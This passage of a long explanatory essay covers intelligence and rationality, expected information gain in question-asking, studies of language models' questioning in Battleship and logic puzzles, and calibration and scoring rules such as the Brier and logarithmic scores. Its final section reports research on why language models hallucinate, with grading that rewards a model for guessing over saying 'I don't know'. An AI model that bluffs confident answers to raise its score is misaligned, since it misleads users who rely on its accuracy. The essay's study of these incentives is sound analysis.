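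Other research finds no rationality separate from intelligence. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh, who analysed data on 1,570 twins. The twins had taken ability tests and a short test of problems with tempting wrong answers. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Bates, who calls the short test "a great little IQ test", found that a single general factor explained the scores on all the tests and that adding a separate factor for rationality did not improve the explanation. Much of the overlap between the short test and the ability tests was genetic.

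He may be right about that test, but it measures the part of rationality closest to what an IQ test measures, since its problems are short arithmetic puzzles with one right answer. It doesn't measure myside bias or how sure people are of what they know. The evidence as a whole suggests that intelligence and rationality are distinct but overlap a good deal, and more than Stanovich's slogan about what intelligence tests miss implies.

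It is less clear what makes up the part of rationality that doesn't overlap with intelligence. Stanovich thinks much of it is people's habits of thinking, such as seeking other points of view before deciding. In one study that Burgoyne and colleagues cite, measures of such habits accounted for only 3% of the differences in rationality beyond what scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, explained. That figure may be too low, because people may not describe their own habits accurately.

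### Narrow and wide uses of the word

Sternberg and Stanovich both think that IQ tests leave out something important, but Sternberg prefers to widen the word "intelligence" to include it. Sternberg (2018) argues in *Speculations on the Role of Successful Intelligence in Solving Contemporary World Problems* that society needs "successful intelligence", which includes common sense, creativity and wisdom as well as what the tests measure. Stanovich (2018), in *How to Think Rationally about World Problems*, agrees that qualities other than intelligence matter, especially rationality. They also disagree about what these qualities can achieve. Stanovich thinks that no gain in intelligence, rationality or wisdom would settle how much inequality or pollution to accept, because people's values conflict.

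Stanovich objects to using the word "intelligence" more broadly because, after a century of testing, people associate it with IQ. If they hear that good judgement is a kind of intelligence, they will expect people who score high on IQ tests to have good judgement. Critics of IQ tests who use the word for every ability they admire therefore make the tests seem more important.

The narrow use also keeps intelligence as one trait that psychologists can measure, and lets them test how strongly it correlates with rationality. Burgoyne and colleagues could not have found a correlation of .54 between the two if intelligence included rationality by definition. The drawback is that rationality, as a separate concept, is much less unified than intelligence, since Stanovich accepts that it is a mixture of many skills and kinds of knowledge.

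A wider use fits how people praise and blame each other. When a brilliant engineer sends her savings to a fraudster she met online, her friends are more likely to call her stupid than irrational. They know she can do differential equations, and they blame her for not stopping to think, which she could have done. We seldom blame people for being slow at puzzles, so "stupid" as a reproach is often about what Stanovich calls the reflective mind. He attributes the apparent contradiction of a smart person being stupid to ordinary language, because dictionaries define "stupid" both as slow to learn and as tending to make poor decisions.

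Formal definitions of intelligence can be broad too. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025) quotes one that includes the capacity to "think with rationality". Stanovich objects that intelligence tests don't match such definitions. Anyone who adopts one can't treat an IQ score as a measure of all of intelligence, and needs another way to measure the rest.

### The overconfident solver

Stanovich and West list overconfidence about one's knowledge as a failure of epistemic rationality. By their account, the solver, who is 90% confident in her answers but gets 80% of them right, is intelligent and somewhat irrational. People who use "intelligence" more broadly can say that her intelligence itself is flawed, because judging well includes judging one's own answers.

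Stanovich's theory also suggests different reasons for her mistake. She may never stop to ask how she could be wrong, which would be a fault of the reflective mind. She may never have learned what "90%" commits her to, which would be a gap in her mindware. Or she may sincerely try to judge how likely each answer is to be right, but be unable to tell. That looks more like a limit on what her mind can work out, and calling her irrational for it would be odd.

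One way to find out is to help her. Stanovich told Visser in 2009 that people who practise telling themselves to "think of the opposite" become less overconfident. If the solver does this and her confidence falls to 80%, she could have done better all along, though she might just have taken ten points off every answer, with no better idea of which twenty are wrong. A warning alone may not be enough, because she may agree that most people are overconfident but think that she is an exception. Stanovich told Orbiter that people see other people's biases more easily than their own, and that in his research the more able people were no better in this respect.

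Suppose the examiner adds a final question asking how many of the first hundred the solver got right. The only correct answer is eighty, and she will say ninety. If IQ tests had always included this question, she would lose marks for her overconfidence, and it would count against her intelligence even on the narrow use. So the line between intelligence and rationality depends partly on which questions the test makers happened to choose. Stanovich could reply that the extra question prompts her to assess herself, and so can't show whether she would have done it unprompted. That is a good reply if she is overconfident because she never checks how well she did, but if she checks carefully and still says ninety, her mistake is much like any other wrong answer.

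## Asking good questions

If the overconfident solver had asked herself how many of her hundred answers were wrong, she might have caught her mistake before the examiner did. Structured tests don't require asking questions, so the answerer who never asks can get full marks. Anyone who thinks this answerer lacks something needs a way to tell good questions from bad ones.

A question is good if its answer is likely to help the asker learn or do what she wants, and to help enough to be worth the effort of asking. This depends on who is asking and when. "Does this train go uptown?" is a good question for a visitor but not for the driver, who already knows the answer.

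Some classroom researchers judge questions by their type instead. They count "why", "how" and "what if" questions as deep, and find that the proportion of deep questions in a class correlates with students' exam scores. But Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018) point out in *Do People Ask Good Questions?* that even a deep question can be uninformative if the learner already knows the answer. A measure of a question's quality therefore has to start from what the asker knows.

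### Expected information gain

Suppose a doctor has narrowed a patient's illness down to eight possibilities, all equally likely. To compare the questions she might ask, we need a number for how uncertain she is. The usual choice is entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability of one possibility, and Σ means adding up the results for all of them. H is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit. With eight equally likely illnesses, H is 3 bits, because it takes three halvings to get from eight to one.

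The expected information gain of a question Q is the average amount by which the answer will reduce this uncertainty:

EIG(Q) = H(before) − Σ P(a) × H(after a)

Here a is a possible answer, P(a) is the chance of getting it, and H(after a) is the uncertainty that would remain. Suppose four of the eight illnesses always cause a rash and the other four never do. The doctor can ask whether the patient has a rash, or do a test that shows whether he has one particular illness, X.

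| Question | Answer | Chance | Illnesses left | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a rash? | Yes | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| | No | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| Is it X? | Yes | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| | No | 7/8 | 7 | 2.81 |

Asking about the rash always leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so it yields 1 bit. Asking about X leaves 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits on average, so it yields 0.54. A "yes" to X would settle the diagnosis, but the doctor will hear it only one time in eight. Halving the list each time takes three questions, while asking about the illnesses one at a time takes 4.4 on average and up to seven.

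A yes-or-no question can yield at most 1 bit on average. "Which of the eight is it?" would yield all 3 bits, but the patient doesn't know the answer. By this measure, the best question is always one that asks for the whole solution, so the formula is useful only for comparing questions that somebody can answer.

Unreliable answers give less information. If the answer to either question is wrong one time in ten, the doctor has to subtract the 0.47 bits of uncertainty that these errors add. The question about the rash then yields 0.53 bits and the question about X only 0.25.

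### When the less informative question is worth more

Suppose X is the only one of the eight illnesses that needs treatment today. Untreated, it will do the patient 100 units of harm, and the side effects of the treatment do 10 units of harm to anyone who takes it. If the doctor can't ask anything, she should treat him, because treatment does 10 units of harm for certain, whereas waiting does 100 × 1/8 = 12.5 units on average.

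Now suppose she can ask one question, and that X is among the illnesses that cause a rash. If the patient has a rash, the chance that he has X rises to a quarter, and she should treat him. If he has no rash, she can safely wait. She does 10 units of harm half the time and none the other half, so the average harm is 5 units. If she tests for X instead, she will treat him only when he has it, and the average falls to 1.25. The amount by which a question reduces the average harm is called the value of the information. It is 5 units for the question about the rash and 8.75 for the question about X, although the question about X yields only about half as many bits.

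An informative question can even be worth nothing. If untreated X did only 30 units of harm, the doctor would wait, because the expected harm would be 3.75 units. A rash would raise that to 7.5, still less than the harm of the treatment, so she would wait whatever the patient said, even though the answer would give her 1 bit of information. The test for X would still reduce the expected harm by 2.5 units.

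Rothe and colleagues give the example of asking whether a mushroom is poisonous, which is useful only to someone who might eat it. But usefulness isn't always the better measure of a question. To calculate it, the asker has to know what she might do and how bad each mistake would be, and a scientist starting an investigation often doesn't know either. She then has good reason to ask whatever will tell her the most.

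### Where the list of possibilities comes from

Both measures rank questions against a list of possibilities the asker already has, as Savage's cook did in her small world of good and rotten eggs. If the patient has a ninth illness that isn't on the doctor's list of eight, the doctor can ask three excellent questions, each halving the list, and still arrive at the wrong diagnosis.

Many psychologists have used expected information gain as a theory of how people seek information. On this theory, a child playing with a new toy chooses what to try next much as a good scientist chooses an experiment. Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis (2019), in *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry*, call the theory perhaps the most successful account of this ability. But they argue that research based on it often avoids the most interesting questions, such as how people come up with their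 hypotheses.

A famous experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason shows why good questions matter. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed "even numbers going up by two" and tried sets like 4, 6, 8, which fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

Suppose someone has thought of only two rules, "even numbers going up by two" and "any numbers going up by two", and finds them equally likely. Trying 4, 6, 8 yields 0 bits because both rules predict a yes, and trying 3, 5, 7 yields 1 bit because only the second rule does. Trying 1, 2, 10 also yields 0 bits because both rules predict a no, but it is the best of the three to try, since Wason would say yes and she would learn that both her rules were wrong. It scores 0 bits because the formula is based on the assumption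 that one of her rules is right.

Sometimes an asker could list every possibility in principle, but there are too many to do so in practice. Without causal loops, two things can be causally related in 3 ways, three things in 25, four in 543 and five in 29,281. People can't weigh thousands of hypotheses at once, so they must be working with a short list, which limits how good their questions can be.

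### Meno's paradox

Plato described a version of this difficulty in his dialogue *Meno*. Socrates and Meno are trying to work out what virtue is, and Meno asks how anyone can look for something without knowing at all what it is, and how they would know they had found it even if they came across it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which nobody can inquire into what he knows, because he already knows it, or into what he doesn't know, because he doesn't know what to look for.

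The usual reply is that we can know something about a thing without knowing everything about it. A man who can't remember an actor's name may still reject wrong names and recognise the right one immediately. The doctor doesn't know which of the eight illnesses her patient has, but she knows the signs of each, so she knows what to look for.

This reply solves the paradox only for someone whose list includes the answer. A doctor who knows eight illnesses can't test for a ninth she has never heard of, but she can notice a symptom that none of the eight would cause and ask what else might cause it. Noticing something that doesn't fit often leads to a question outside the list, but she has to know the eight illnesses well to notice it.

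Socrates responds to Meno by questioning a slave boy who has never learned geometry. He draws a square with sides two feet long and asks how long the sides would be if the area were doubled to eight square feet. The boy confidently says four feet, which would give sixteen square feet. Then he tries three feet, which would give nine, and finally admits that he doesn't know. Socrates says the boy is better off now, because he will be glad to search for the answer. With more prompting, the boy sees that the side he needs is the diagonal of the original square.

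Socrates concludes from the boy's right answer that his soul is remembering what it knew before birth. But Socrates chose all the questions, and without them the boy would have been content with his answer of four feet.

### Friedman on inquiring and believing

The philosopher Jane Friedman's "The Epistemic and the Zetetic" (2020) gives a reason to doubt that a perfectly rational believer would also be a good inquirer. Its title contrasts norms for believing with norms for inquiring ("zetetic" comes from the Greek for seeking).

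Suppose you want to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has, so you stand outside and count them. A sensible rule for inquiry is that if you want to settle a question, you should do what settling it requires, which here means concentrating on the count. A familiar rule for belief is that you may believe whatever you have excellent evidence for. On the street you have excellent evidence about the colour of people's coats, the numbers of the buses and what the couple next to you are arguing about, but if you form all the beliefs this evidence supports, you will lose count. The rule for belief therefore permits what the rule for inquiry forbids, and Friedman thinks we may have to rethink the familiar rules for belief as a result.

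One could remove the clash by replying that the rules for belief cover only what to think about a matter if you consider it, not which matters to consider.

But then someone could follow every rule for belief perfectly and still have no guidance on what to look into. A person who answers questions but never asks any could be in this position.

### Recognising a good question and inventing one

Rothe and colleagues used a version of Battleship to test how close people come to asking the best question. A blue, a red and a purple ship are hidden on a six-by-six grid, in one of about 1.6 million possible arrangements. Forty people saw 18 partly uncovered grids and typed one question about each in their own words. The researchers turned each question into a small program, ran it on every arrangement still possible, and calculated the question's expected information gain.

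People asked sensible questions, but seldom the best ones. Of the 605 questions analysed, only 3% asked for something the grid already showed, and people adapted their questions to the grid in front of them. But on all 18 grids, the most common level of question quality was well below the maximum, and the correlation between how often people asked a question and its information gain was only .16. Nearly a third of the questions asked for the length of a ship. Only 8% asked where a piece of a ship was, although such questions can be especially useful.

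In a second experiment, 45 people ranked six ready-made questions for each of the same grids. Their average rankings correlated with information gain at .89. The correlation was almost the same (.87) in a third experiment, where 41 people ranked the questions, heard the answer to their top-ranked one and could earn money by guessing the colours of the covered squares.

The people who ranked questions also took usefulness into account. Learning the length of the red ship rules out many arrangements, but it hardly helps someone colour in the squares if they don't know where the ship is. For 36 of the 45 people in the second experiment, the number of colouring mistakes a question would prevent was a better predictor of their choices than information gain.

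The contrast between .16 and .89 probably exaggerates the gap between inventing good questions and recognising them. Averaging the rankings of dozens of people smooths out their individual mistakes. In the first experiment, people earned the same 20 cents for any valid question, so they had little reason to search for a better one. But the gap is so large that these two factors are unlikely to explain all of it. Ranking six given questions is a structured test, so a multiple-choice test of question-asking would miss the part that people find hardest, which is inventing a good question.

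### Finding a problem

People who invent their own questions in Battleship are still working on a problem the researchers set. In the 1960s the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied how people find their own problems to work on. They showed 31 students at a Chicago art school a collection of objects and asked each student to arrange some of them and draw the result. Some students quickly chose a few objects, settled on a composition and spent their time drawing it. Others handled many objects, examined them closely, chose unusual ones and kept changing the composition as they drew.

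Art experts judged the drawings of the students who had searched to be more original. About seven years later, those students were on the whole more successful as artists, and the link remained after about eighteen years. But 31 students is a small group, and success in art also depends on money, dealers and luck. The students who searched may also have been more committed to art from the start, and that commitment, rather than the searching, may have led to their success.

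A 2020 meta-analysis by Abdulla, Paek and others found an average correlation of .22 between problem finding and creativity, so either one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The correlation is close to that between creative achievement and divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas.

Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues gave tests of this kind to 90 sixth-grade children. The children listed uses for a spoon, a wheel and a toothbrush, said what abstract figures might represent, and listed problems they might have in various parts of their lives. Scores for listing problems correlated at .71 to .76 with how many kinds of use the children thought of, but at only .14 to .31 with their scores on the figures. Much of the higher correlation may reflect how readily a child writes long lists of words.

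The larger difficulty is that such tests reward the number and variety of problems, not whether any of them is worth solving. The children could list imaginary problems and were told that more was better. In an earlier study that the researchers review, divergent thinking correlated at .41 with the number of problems people produced and at −.08, practically zero, with the quality of those problems. The philosopher C. S. Peirce held that real questions come from "living" doubt, not from "paper doubts", which *Progress in Psychological Science* describes as questions that come from a compulsive need to ask. The problems a child lists because a tester wants them are mostly paper doubts, whereas the art students at least had to keep working on the problem they chose until they finished the drawing.

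### Do intelligent people ask better questions?

In *The Psychology of Question Asking*, Raz and Kenett bring together decades of research from fields including child development, education and artificial intelligence. They propose a framework in which people seek information by repeatedly asking questions. Few experiments have directly compared people's questions with their intelligence, but Sasson-Lazovsky, Pnueli and Kenett (2025) did so in *Spot the spy*.

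In one online game, the player has to find a spy among 50 people in a room by asking a chatbot yes-or-no questions, such as whether the spy wears glasses. Players can cross off suspects as they go and have up to five guesses. The researchers scored each question by the share of the 50 suspects that the player crossed off after it. The first question counts in full, the second for half, the third for a third, and so on. A player who crosses off 25 suspects after the first question and 12 after the second has a score of 0.5 + 0.24/2 = 0.62 so far.

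Among 103 people who played online, this score correlated at .41 with a short test of reasoning about picture sequences and at .33 with how many animals people could name in two minutes. In a second study, with 100 university students, reasoning correlated at .21 with the number of suspects players crossed off. Given the sample sizes, both reasoning results are compatible with a true correlation between about .25 and .4. Students also vary less in ability than the public, which could explain the lower figure.

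The link is therefore real but modest, and the scores depend on more than the quality of the questions. A player who asked excellent questions but kept track of the suspects in her head, without crossing anyone off, would score zero. The researchers also calculated many correlations without correcting for their number, so some probably arose by chance.

Among the 37 students with the highest reasoning scores, those who rated themselves more curious crossed off fewer suspects (−.43). Scores on a test of creative uses for everyday objects were unrelated to performance in either study. Perhaps the game is too much like a puzzle to reward curiosity or originality, since players know exactly what they are looking for and can see all the possibilities.

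### Machines that answer better than they ask

Correlations between people can't show whether someone can be good at answering questions but not at asking them, because people who are good at either have often had the same sort of education. Language models are a useful test case because their makers have trained them mainly to answer.

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Battleship played by a Captain and a Spotter. The Captain sees only part of an eight-by-eight grid and can ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions and fire up to 40 shots. The Spotter sees the whole grid and answers the questions. Forty-two people played 126 games. The researchers then tested three models as Captain on the same grids: Meta's Llama 4 Scout (2025) and OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5 (2025).

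Llama 4 Scout wasted 18.5% of its questions on things it could already have worked out, and GPT-4o wasted 14.6%. People and GPT-5 rarely did this. They also asked only about eight of their fifteen questions per game and kept some for later, while the weaker models used nearly all of theirs.

The researchers then had each model propose up to ten questions at a time, and a program picked the one with the highest expected information gain. They assumed that one answer in ten would be wrong, so no question could yield more than 0.53 bits. The chosen questions reached up to 94% of that limit, and wasted questions almost disappeared. But the weaker models' targeting scores, which run from 0 to 1, rose by less than 0.03, because better questions were of little use when the models still made poor use of the answers. When the program also chose the shots and decided when to shoot, Llama 4 Scout's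 score rose from 0.37 to 0.76, and it beat the human players in about four out of five comparisons.

The program could do all this because the rules of Battleship determine which grids are possible. The researchers wrote that knowledge into the program by hand, and they point out that in less well-defined settings a system might have to learn it.

Sometimes a model has the knowledge it needs but asks the wrong kind of question. *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Meta's Llama 3.3 70B could identify a hidden object by asking up to 50 questions. When the model could ask any question, 94% of its questions were yes-or-no, and it succeeded in 39.4% of games. When it could ask only open-ended questions, such as what material the object is, it succeeded in 97.4%. Part of the gain came from the answers, since a description can convey much more than a yes. But the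 model could have asked open-ended questions in the unrestricted games too, and it mostly didn't.

Reasoning before replying can also help a model ask good questions. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) had models identify one of 40 large cities with up to 30 yes-or-no questions. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B can either reason step by step before it replies or reply directly. When it couldn't see the list of cities, it found the right one in 94% of games with reasoning and 8% without. When it could see the remaining cities, it succeeded in 77% of games even without reasoning. But an older model of the same size, Llama 3.1 8B, needed neither reasoning nor the list to succeed in 81% of games.

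The clearest evidence that skill at asking questions and skill at answering them can differ comes from MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems with missing facts in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026). In a simple problem of this type, you have to find out whether Ann will come to a party, knowing that she will come if Bob and Carol both come and will otherwise stay at home. If you ask about Bob and he isn't coming, then Ann isn't either. If he is coming, you still have to ask about Carol. Suppose Bob and Carol each have an independent one in two chance of coming. Learning that Bob is coming then raises the chance that Ann will come from one in four to one in two, so if you stop there, you are less certain than before you asked.

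The models included GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and several open models. On the logic problems, they reached the right answer when the researchers gave them the missing facts, so they could do the reasoning. They also nearly always detected that something was missing. But when a problem lacked two facts, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. No model named exactly the facts it needed more than 40% of the time when two were missing, or more than 20% when three were. Telling them how many facts were missing helped only a little. When they could ask one question at a time, they often stopped too early.

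On the logic problems, models that asked an irrelevant first question but a relevant second one got enough information nearly as often as those that started well. When more facts were missing, success depended more on continuing to ask. In another part of the study, the researchers gave different models the same finished game of Twenty Questions and asked each to name the hidden thing. Some did much better than others, so, as in Battleship, the models differed partly in how they used the answers.

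These results are about particular models, and companies have since released much stronger ones. The best now explore the ARC games efficiently, so the gap between answering and asking may have narrowed. Huang and colleagues also kept their problems simple. Every question was equally easy to ask, and only facts were missing, never rules or possibilities that nobody had thought of.

### What the asker has to know

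The logic problems show that a system able to reach an answer can still fail to ask for the facts it needs, so answering well doesn't guarantee asking well. But the two abilities aren't wholly separate. In Battleship, GPT-5 was the best of the three models at both asking and answering. Qwen3-8B asked better questions when it reasoned, and in Spot the Spy the better reasoners tended to be the better askers.

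Asking good questions also depends on knowledge. Rothe and colleagues mention a doctor who asks whether a patient has travelled abroad in the past 21 days, since a "no" could rule out many exotic diseases. A clever person with no medical training would be unlikely to think of this question, because she doesn't know that the diseases exist or how long they take to appear. Being good at choosing between questions wouldn't make up for that. So a test of how well people ask questions about a subject is partly a test of what they know about it, and a fair comparison has to give everyone the same knowledge, as Battleship does with its simple rules.

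An examiner can test how well someone chooses questions when the list of possibilities is fixed, as it is for the doctor considering eight illnesses. The examiner describes the situation, asks "What would be the best question here?" and marks the reply by its information gain. The answerer who never asks would get full marks, so a defender of the right-answers view may say that choosing a question is just another problem with a right answer. This works less well for Wason's puzzle, where the examiner would give no credit for the most important question unless they had already thought of the right rule.

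Even if the answerer could pass such a test, somebody would have to tell it that a question was needed. It might fail to ask because it doesn't care, like a retired mathematician who has lost interest in mathematics but is no less intelligent than before. Or it might not notice that anything is missing, which looks much more like a failure of intelligence. Today's AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems, but people posed those problems, so the successes are weak evidence of whether the systems would notice what is missing. The models in MT-InfoSeek did notice that they lacked information, but they thought they had enough before they did.

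## Calibrated confidence and how it is scored

The models in the MT-InfoSeek experiments often stopped asking questions too early. To decide whether to ask another question, act, or say "I don't know", a person or a machine has to judge how likely its current answer is to be right. Weather forecasters, examiners and AI researchers have all found ways to score that judgement. These methods differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence, and some rank an overconfident solver below someone who knows nothing.

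### Calibration and resolution

Strictly, a person is calibrated only if their confidence matches their accuracy at every confidence level they use. The statistician Philip Dawid set out this requirement in 1982. A weather forecaster can fail it even if her average forecast matches the average frequency of rain. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, she could get the average right by forecasting 60% on odd dates and 0% on even ones, whichever days it rained.

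It takes many forecasts to check someone's calibration. If a person who says she is 90% sure of each answer gets eight out of ten right, she may still be well calibrated, because a well-calibrated person would get eight or fewer right about a quarter of the time. If she gets eighty out of a hundred right, as the overconfident solver does, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a well-calibrated person would do that badly only about twice in a thousand tries.

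We want more from a forecaster than calibration. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in the same town, and Anna forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. Bea forecasts 80% on a third of days and 5% on the rest, and it rains on 80% of the first group and 5% of the second. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Bea's forecasts help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

Bea has better resolution, which is how much the actual frequency of rain varies between groups of days given different forecasts. Anna gives every day the same number, so her resolution is zero, and changing that number wouldn't make her forecasts more useful. Resolution doesn't depend on the numbers themselves. If a printing error swapped Bea's 80% and 5%, her forecasts would be badly calibrated but have the same resolution, and a reader who noticed the error could swap the numbers back.

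### The Brier score

In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a score that depends on both qualities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

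Suppose an examiner asks a hundred yes-or-no questions, and "yes" is the right answer to half of them. Someone who is calibrated but knows none of the answers gives "yes" a 50% chance each time, so his penalty is 0.5² = 0.25 on every question. An overconfident solver gives "yes" a 90% chance when she thinks the answer is yes and a 10% chance when she thinks it is no. She is right 80% of the time, and her penalty is 0.1² = 0.01 for each right answer and 0.9² = 0.81 for each wrong one. Her average penalty is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17.

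In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between what the forecaster says and what happens in each group of cases. The name is misleading, because 0 is the best value.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between what happens in each group and what happens overall.
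- Uncertainty is the overall frequency of the event times the frequency of its not happening. It depends only on the questions.

Suppose the solver makes as many mistakes when the answer is yes as when it is no. Then she says 90% fifty times, and the answer is yes forty of those times. She says 10% the other fifty times, and the answer is yes ten of those times. In both groups her number is 10 points off, so her reliability is 0.1² = 0.01. In both groups the frequency of "yes" is 30 points away from the overall 50%, so her resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. The uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so her Brier score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17.

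The table compares her with the ignoramus and with two other versions of herself who also get eighty questions right. One says 80% or 20% instead of 90% or 10%. The other is certain about the sixty answers she knows and says 50% on the remaining forty, where she guesses and gets half right.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoramus (50%) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
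| Solver (90% or 10%) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Solver (80% or 20%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Solver who knows when she is guessing | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. The ignoramus is calibrated without knowing anything about the subject, and the solver could become calibrated by looking up her past results and lowering her confidence in every answer by ten points. That would improve her score by only 0.01. Telling her guesses from her knowledge, an ability psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, would improve it by another 0.06.

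This score also penalizes overconfidence surprisingly little. If the solver claimed to be 100% certain of every answer, she would score 0.20, which is still better than the ignoramus's score.

### The logarithmic score

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a harsher score in 1952. The penalty is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in bits, the unit Shannon used for uncertainty. The ignoramus always loses 1 bit. The solver, who says 90%, loses 0.15 bits when she is right and 3.32 bits when she is wrong, for an average of 0.79.

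| What the judge says | Brier score | Logarithmic score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoramus: 50% | 0.250 | 1.00 |
| Solver: 80% or 20% | 0.160 | 0.72 |
| Solver: 90% or 10% | 0.170 | 0.79 |
| Solver: 99% or 1% | 0.196 | 1.34 |
| Solver: 100% or 0% | 0.200 | Infinite |

If the solver claims more than about 96% confidence, she does worse than the ignoramus on this score, even though she gets eighty questions right and he gets fifty. One wrong answer given with complete certainty produces an infinite penalty, which no number of right answers can make up for. Under the Brier score, the largest penalty for a single answer is 1.

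The two scores rank a solver with 99% confidence and an ignoramus in opposite orders, so they can't settle which is better. Anyone who calls one better than the other has in effect already decided how much self-assessment should count.

### Proper scoring rules

One way to try to choose a score is to ask whether it is fair to someone who reports her confidence honestly, and some scores are not. Suppose the penalty is the unsquared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for yes, 0 for no). A woman who is 80% sure that the answer is yes would expect a penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 if she said 80%, but only 0.20 if she claimed to be certain, so this score gives her a reason to exaggerate.

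A scoring rule is proper if nobody can improve her expected score by stating a probability other than the one she believes. It is strictly proper if every other number gives her a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper. If she believes *p* and says *q*, her expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Her choice of *q* doesn't affect *p*(1 − *p*), and (*q* − *p*)² is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes the probability is 80% but says 90% adds 0.01 to her expected penalty, the same amount the solver lost through poor calibration.

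The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, so both scores reward honesty, and the choice between them depends on how much harm false certainty does. The logarithmic score suits a gambler who bets all his money whenever he feels certain, because he will be ruined the first time he is wrong. For someone who makes many small decisions, an infinite penalty for one mistake is absurd, particularly if the mistake was typing 0 instead of 10.

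A proper score also can't make anyone's beliefs accurate. If the solver believes she is right 90% of the time, she expects a Brier score of 0.09, and saying 90% seems to her the best policy. She will learn that something is wrong only when she sees her actual score of 0.17.

### What ordinary marking does

Most examiners don't ask students how sure they are, and give one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose a test has a hundred questions with five options each, and a student knows the answers to sixty. If she leaves the rest blank, she gets 60. If she guesses, she can expect to get a fifth of the other forty right, for a total of 68. A student who leaves blanks to be honest about what she doesn't know can therefore expect to rank below an equally knowledgeable student who guesses.

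The traditional remedy is to take off a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer, which makes a blind guess worth nothing on average, so she expects 60 whether she guesses or not. But luck would still typically move a guessing student's score by about three marks either way. A timid student who rules out some of the options but still leaves the question blank also loses marks that a bolder one would pick up.

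### Marking students on their probabilities

In 1965 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed that students state a probability for each option instead of picking one. One way to score a five-option question is to add up the squared gaps between the student's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others) and convert the total into marks. A student who is certain and right gets 1 mark, and one who spreads her probability evenly over all five options gets 0. A student who correctly rules out three options and gives 50% to each of the other two gets 0.375. A student who is certain and wrong loses 1.5.

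A student with two options left would also average 0.375 by guessing under the quarter-mark penalty. But each guess would gain her a full mark or lose her a quarter, depending on luck, whereas de Finetti's method gives her the same credit every time for what she knows.

Tony Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at University College London, introduced a simpler version in the 1990s. Students choose one of three levels of certainty. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks depending on the level, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. The middle level is best for someone between 67% and 80% sure, and the top level for someone surer than that. The overconfident solver would choose the top level every time and average 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 marks. A well-calibrated solver who was also right 80% of the time would be on the border between the top two levels and would average 1.2 with either, so overconfidence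 would not lower her score here.

Few schools or examination boards adopted such methods. Students have to learn the rules and practise with them, and stating probabilities takes time they could spend on more questions. Researchers who compared these methods with ordinary marking generally found only modest improvements in how consistently a test ranked students. Some people also worried that the marks would partly reflect how willing a student was to take risks.

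A proper score encourages honesty only in people who want the best average score, and students often want something else. Suppose the pass mark is 61 and our student knows sixty answers. With the quarter-mark penalty, guessing doesn't change her expected score, but she will certainly fail if she leaves the other forty questions blank, and she has about a 40% chance of passing if she guesses them all. She would have the same reason to exaggerate her confidence on a test that asked for probabilities.

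### Why language models guess

Similar incentives affect AI systems. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible false statements hallucinations.

According to the paper, the problem starts when a model learns to predict text. Suppose it has never read a certain person's birthday, but has learned that birthdays are spread fairly evenly over the year. It may give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, which is as well calibrated as the ignoramus's 50%. The ignoramus tells us he is guessing, but if the model writes down one date, the reader sees a definite answer that will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, a model trained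 only to predict text will have an error rate on such facts at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Developers then train the model further, partly to stop it making things up. The researchers argue that right-or-wrong grading works against this. Suppose Models A and B each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. On the other 40, A says "I don't know" and B guesses, getting one in ten right. B scores 64 and A scores 60, so a developer who picks the model with the higher score will pick B, even though B gives 36 wrong answers and A gives none.

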